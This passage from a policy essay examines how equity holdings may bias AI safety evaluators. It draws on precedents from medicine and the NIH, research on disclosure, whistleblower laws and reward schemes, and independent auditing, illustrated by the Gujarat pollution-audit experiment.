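Charities would depend less on the company's share price if they sold donated shares immediately and invested the money elsewhere, and if the company set the dollar amount of its matching gifts on the day of the pledge. Neither change could happen quickly at Anthropic, where many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

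### Limits and disclosure in medicine

Medical bodies have tried banning some shareholdings. In April 2000, after Jesse Gelsinger's death, the American Society of Gene Therapy declared that researchers who selected patients, obtained their consent or managed their treatment must not hold equity or stock options in the trial's sponsor. The society could only ask its members to comply. But its rule covered people based on their tasks rather than their seniority, and an AI company could apply a similar rule to anyone who chooses safety tests, interprets the results or approves a release.

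Federal rules rely more on disclosure. From 1995, researchers with NIH funding had to tell their universities about relevant holdings worth more than $10,000, or more than 5% of a company. A 2011 revision cut the threshold to $5,000 and added any stake in a private company. The university decides whether a holding is a conflict and what to do about it. The FDA requires drug companies to report any investigator's shareholding of more than $50,000 in a listed sponsor.

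Almost every researcher at a frontier AI company would exceed these limits, so outsiders would learn little from a statement that an evaluator owned shares. A useful register would list the size of the stake, its vesting dates and the owner's role in each release.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions.

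| What the advisers earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, without the guessers knowing | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, with the guessers knowing | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When guessers knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the advisers' greater exaggeration. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or may have expected the guessers to discount their advice. An evaluator who declared $10 million in stock at the start of her report might likewise feel less need to guard against bias.

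The advisers in that experiment could not refuse the conflict. In a 2014 paper, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one, and found that more of them avoided it when they had to disclose it. Disclosure might therefore work better at a company that offered evaluators a cash alternative to equity.

The NIH went further with its own employees. In 2003, the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that drug companies had paid some NIH scientists large consulting fees, and in 2005 the agency banned such consulting. It also ordered thousands of employees to sell their drug and biotechnology shares. After protests, it limited that order to about 200 senior employees, who could keep up to $15,000 of shares in any one company. James Battey, who directed one NIH institute, had said he would leave over the original rule, but he stayed.

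Darren Zinner, Eric Campbell and colleagues later surveyed NIH scientists and found that the proportion with industry ties had fallen from about half to about a third. They found no clear fall in ordinary measures of research output, such as papers, but most scientists thought the rules were too strict. The survey did not measure whether the scientists' judgements became less biased. Few of them can have given up sums as large as those at stake in AI, so the results are a poor guide to how many AI researchers would leave under a similar rule.

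### Legal protection

Whistleblower laws mainly reduce the risk of dismissal. California has long protected employees who report breaches of the law, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that this protection doesn't cover reports of serious risks when no law has been broken. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear protections for whistleblowers, and California passed SB 53, a safety law for frontier AI developers, later that year.

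| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Employees in California | Suspected breaches of any law |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose work covers critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Has covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act |
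| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in Congress | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and "substantial and specific" dangers |

An engineer who comes across an alarming test result may not qualify for whistleblower protection under SB 53, because safety is not part of her job. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The danger must also threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and she may not be able to tell in advance whether it does.

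Congress may override parts of the California law. A House draft reported in June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would also displace state AI laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The European directive makes employers prove that they did not retaliate, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco could not count on it.

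OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade American lawmakers that AI employees needed their own law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called for changes.

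OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to California's law because the bill protects more people and more kinds of disclosure. But the bill counts a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, and Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to any response, however superficial. The bill also doesn't protect someone who goes straight to the press.

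An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, compensation and twice her lost pay, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. But courts have not settled whether lost pay includes unvested equity. Suppose the researcher with $16 million in unvested shares earns a salary of $600,000 and would have received $8 million in shares over the next year. If she wins her job back after a year and only salary counts as lost pay, she would get $1.2 million, about 14% of the $8.6 million she missed. If the shares count too, she would get $17.2 million.

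Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, and they suggest accelerated vesting as part of the remedy. If our researcher had a 60% chance of proving retaliation and then receiving all her unvested shares, her expected loss from reporting to a regulator would fall from $5.8 million to about $3 million.

Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that would make taking back equity unlawful retaliation. They also want Congress to copy an SEC rule that bans agreements that deter reporting, even if the company never enforces them. The federal bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who has already reported, but an employee who doesn't know that might never come forward.

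Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal. If Anthropic told investors that it had thoroughly tested a model, and an employee knew that it had not, she could report the false statement under the act even if the launch was legal. The act would help her less if the company had not misled investors about the danger.

People who reported wrongdoing have often needed protection. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that 57% to 67% suffered retaliation. At least 12 of the 30 had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 13 had feared retaliation. Only two had hesitated because of the harm to their organisation.

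Those answers fit the idea that dismissal deters people more than a fall in the share price does. But 43% of the cases involved governments, whose staff own no shares in their employer. The researchers also chose their cases from lists of people who had spoken up, which excluded anyone whose equity had kept them quiet.

### Rewards and their limits

Moral motives were evident in at least 87% of those cases and financial motives in at least 27%, although only four of the whistleblowers had used a legal process that could pay them. Other research suggests that money encourages reporting. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) cites a study of frauds at large American companies, in which employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where they could claim a reward for reporting fraud against the government, and 14% in other industries. Industries that sell to the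 government may differ in other ways, but rewards also increased reporting in the paper's own experiment, without much weakening people's other motives.

In the 2024 financial year, the SEC paid 47 whistleblowers about $255 million, an average of $5.4 million each. That is close to our researcher's expected loss of $5.8 million, but she could not count on an award. The SEC received about 24,980 tips that year, though two people sent more than half of them. A detailed report from an insider would have a better chance than most, but even a 10% chance of an average award would have an expected value of only $540,000.

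At those odds, an award would have to be $58 million to cover her expected loss. The SEC pays at most 30% of the penalties it collects, so it would have to fine the company about $193 million. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so even if California paid whistleblowers 30%, which it does not, she would get at most $300,000 per violation. She would get no award for reporting a danger that broke no law, because there would be no penalty to share.

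Whistleblower rewards large enough to match AI equity could also lead managers to hide defects from workers. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can help fix it or report it to a regulator. The manager tells the worker if the reward is moderate. If the reward is very large, the worker would rather report the defect than fix it, so the manager keeps it secret. Fewer people then know enough to report it, and the defect may remain.

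The model has not been tested against company data, and it fits AI imperfectly because evaluators often discover hazards themselves. Managers could still divide the tests among several teams so that nobody saw all the results, and give security as the reason. Compensating employees only for lost equity might avoid some of these problems. An employee who expected to break even would have less reason to prefer reporting a hazard to fixing it than one who hoped to win $58 million.

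### Reviewers who ask everyone

Protection and rewards still depend on an employee coming forward. An outside reviewer can question the whole team, so nobody has to volunteer. If the reviewer interviews 20 people in confidence and reports a hazard without naming a source, managers can't easily tell whom to punish.

Some employees would still withhold information, but Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that others may tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. In the most ambitious version of their proposal, reviewers would also examine technical systems every year, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied with the most important parts of its safety framework. But such a review checks whether a company follows its own framework, which may itself allow something dangerous.

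Independent testers can sometimes find a hazard without an employee's help, as METR and Redwood Research did when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. But outsiders with access to secret systems can leak information or create new security weaknesses. A company can also cut off a tester whose findings it dislikes. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal whistleblower proposals do not protect unpaid outside researchers. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. In July 2026, House members from both parties introduced a bill that would provide for audits of frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

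Auditors can have conflicts of interest too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this at randomly selected factories. The regulator assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. According to results published in 2013, these auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories also cut their pollution. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund and let a regulator choose the reviewers, who should own no shares in any AI company.
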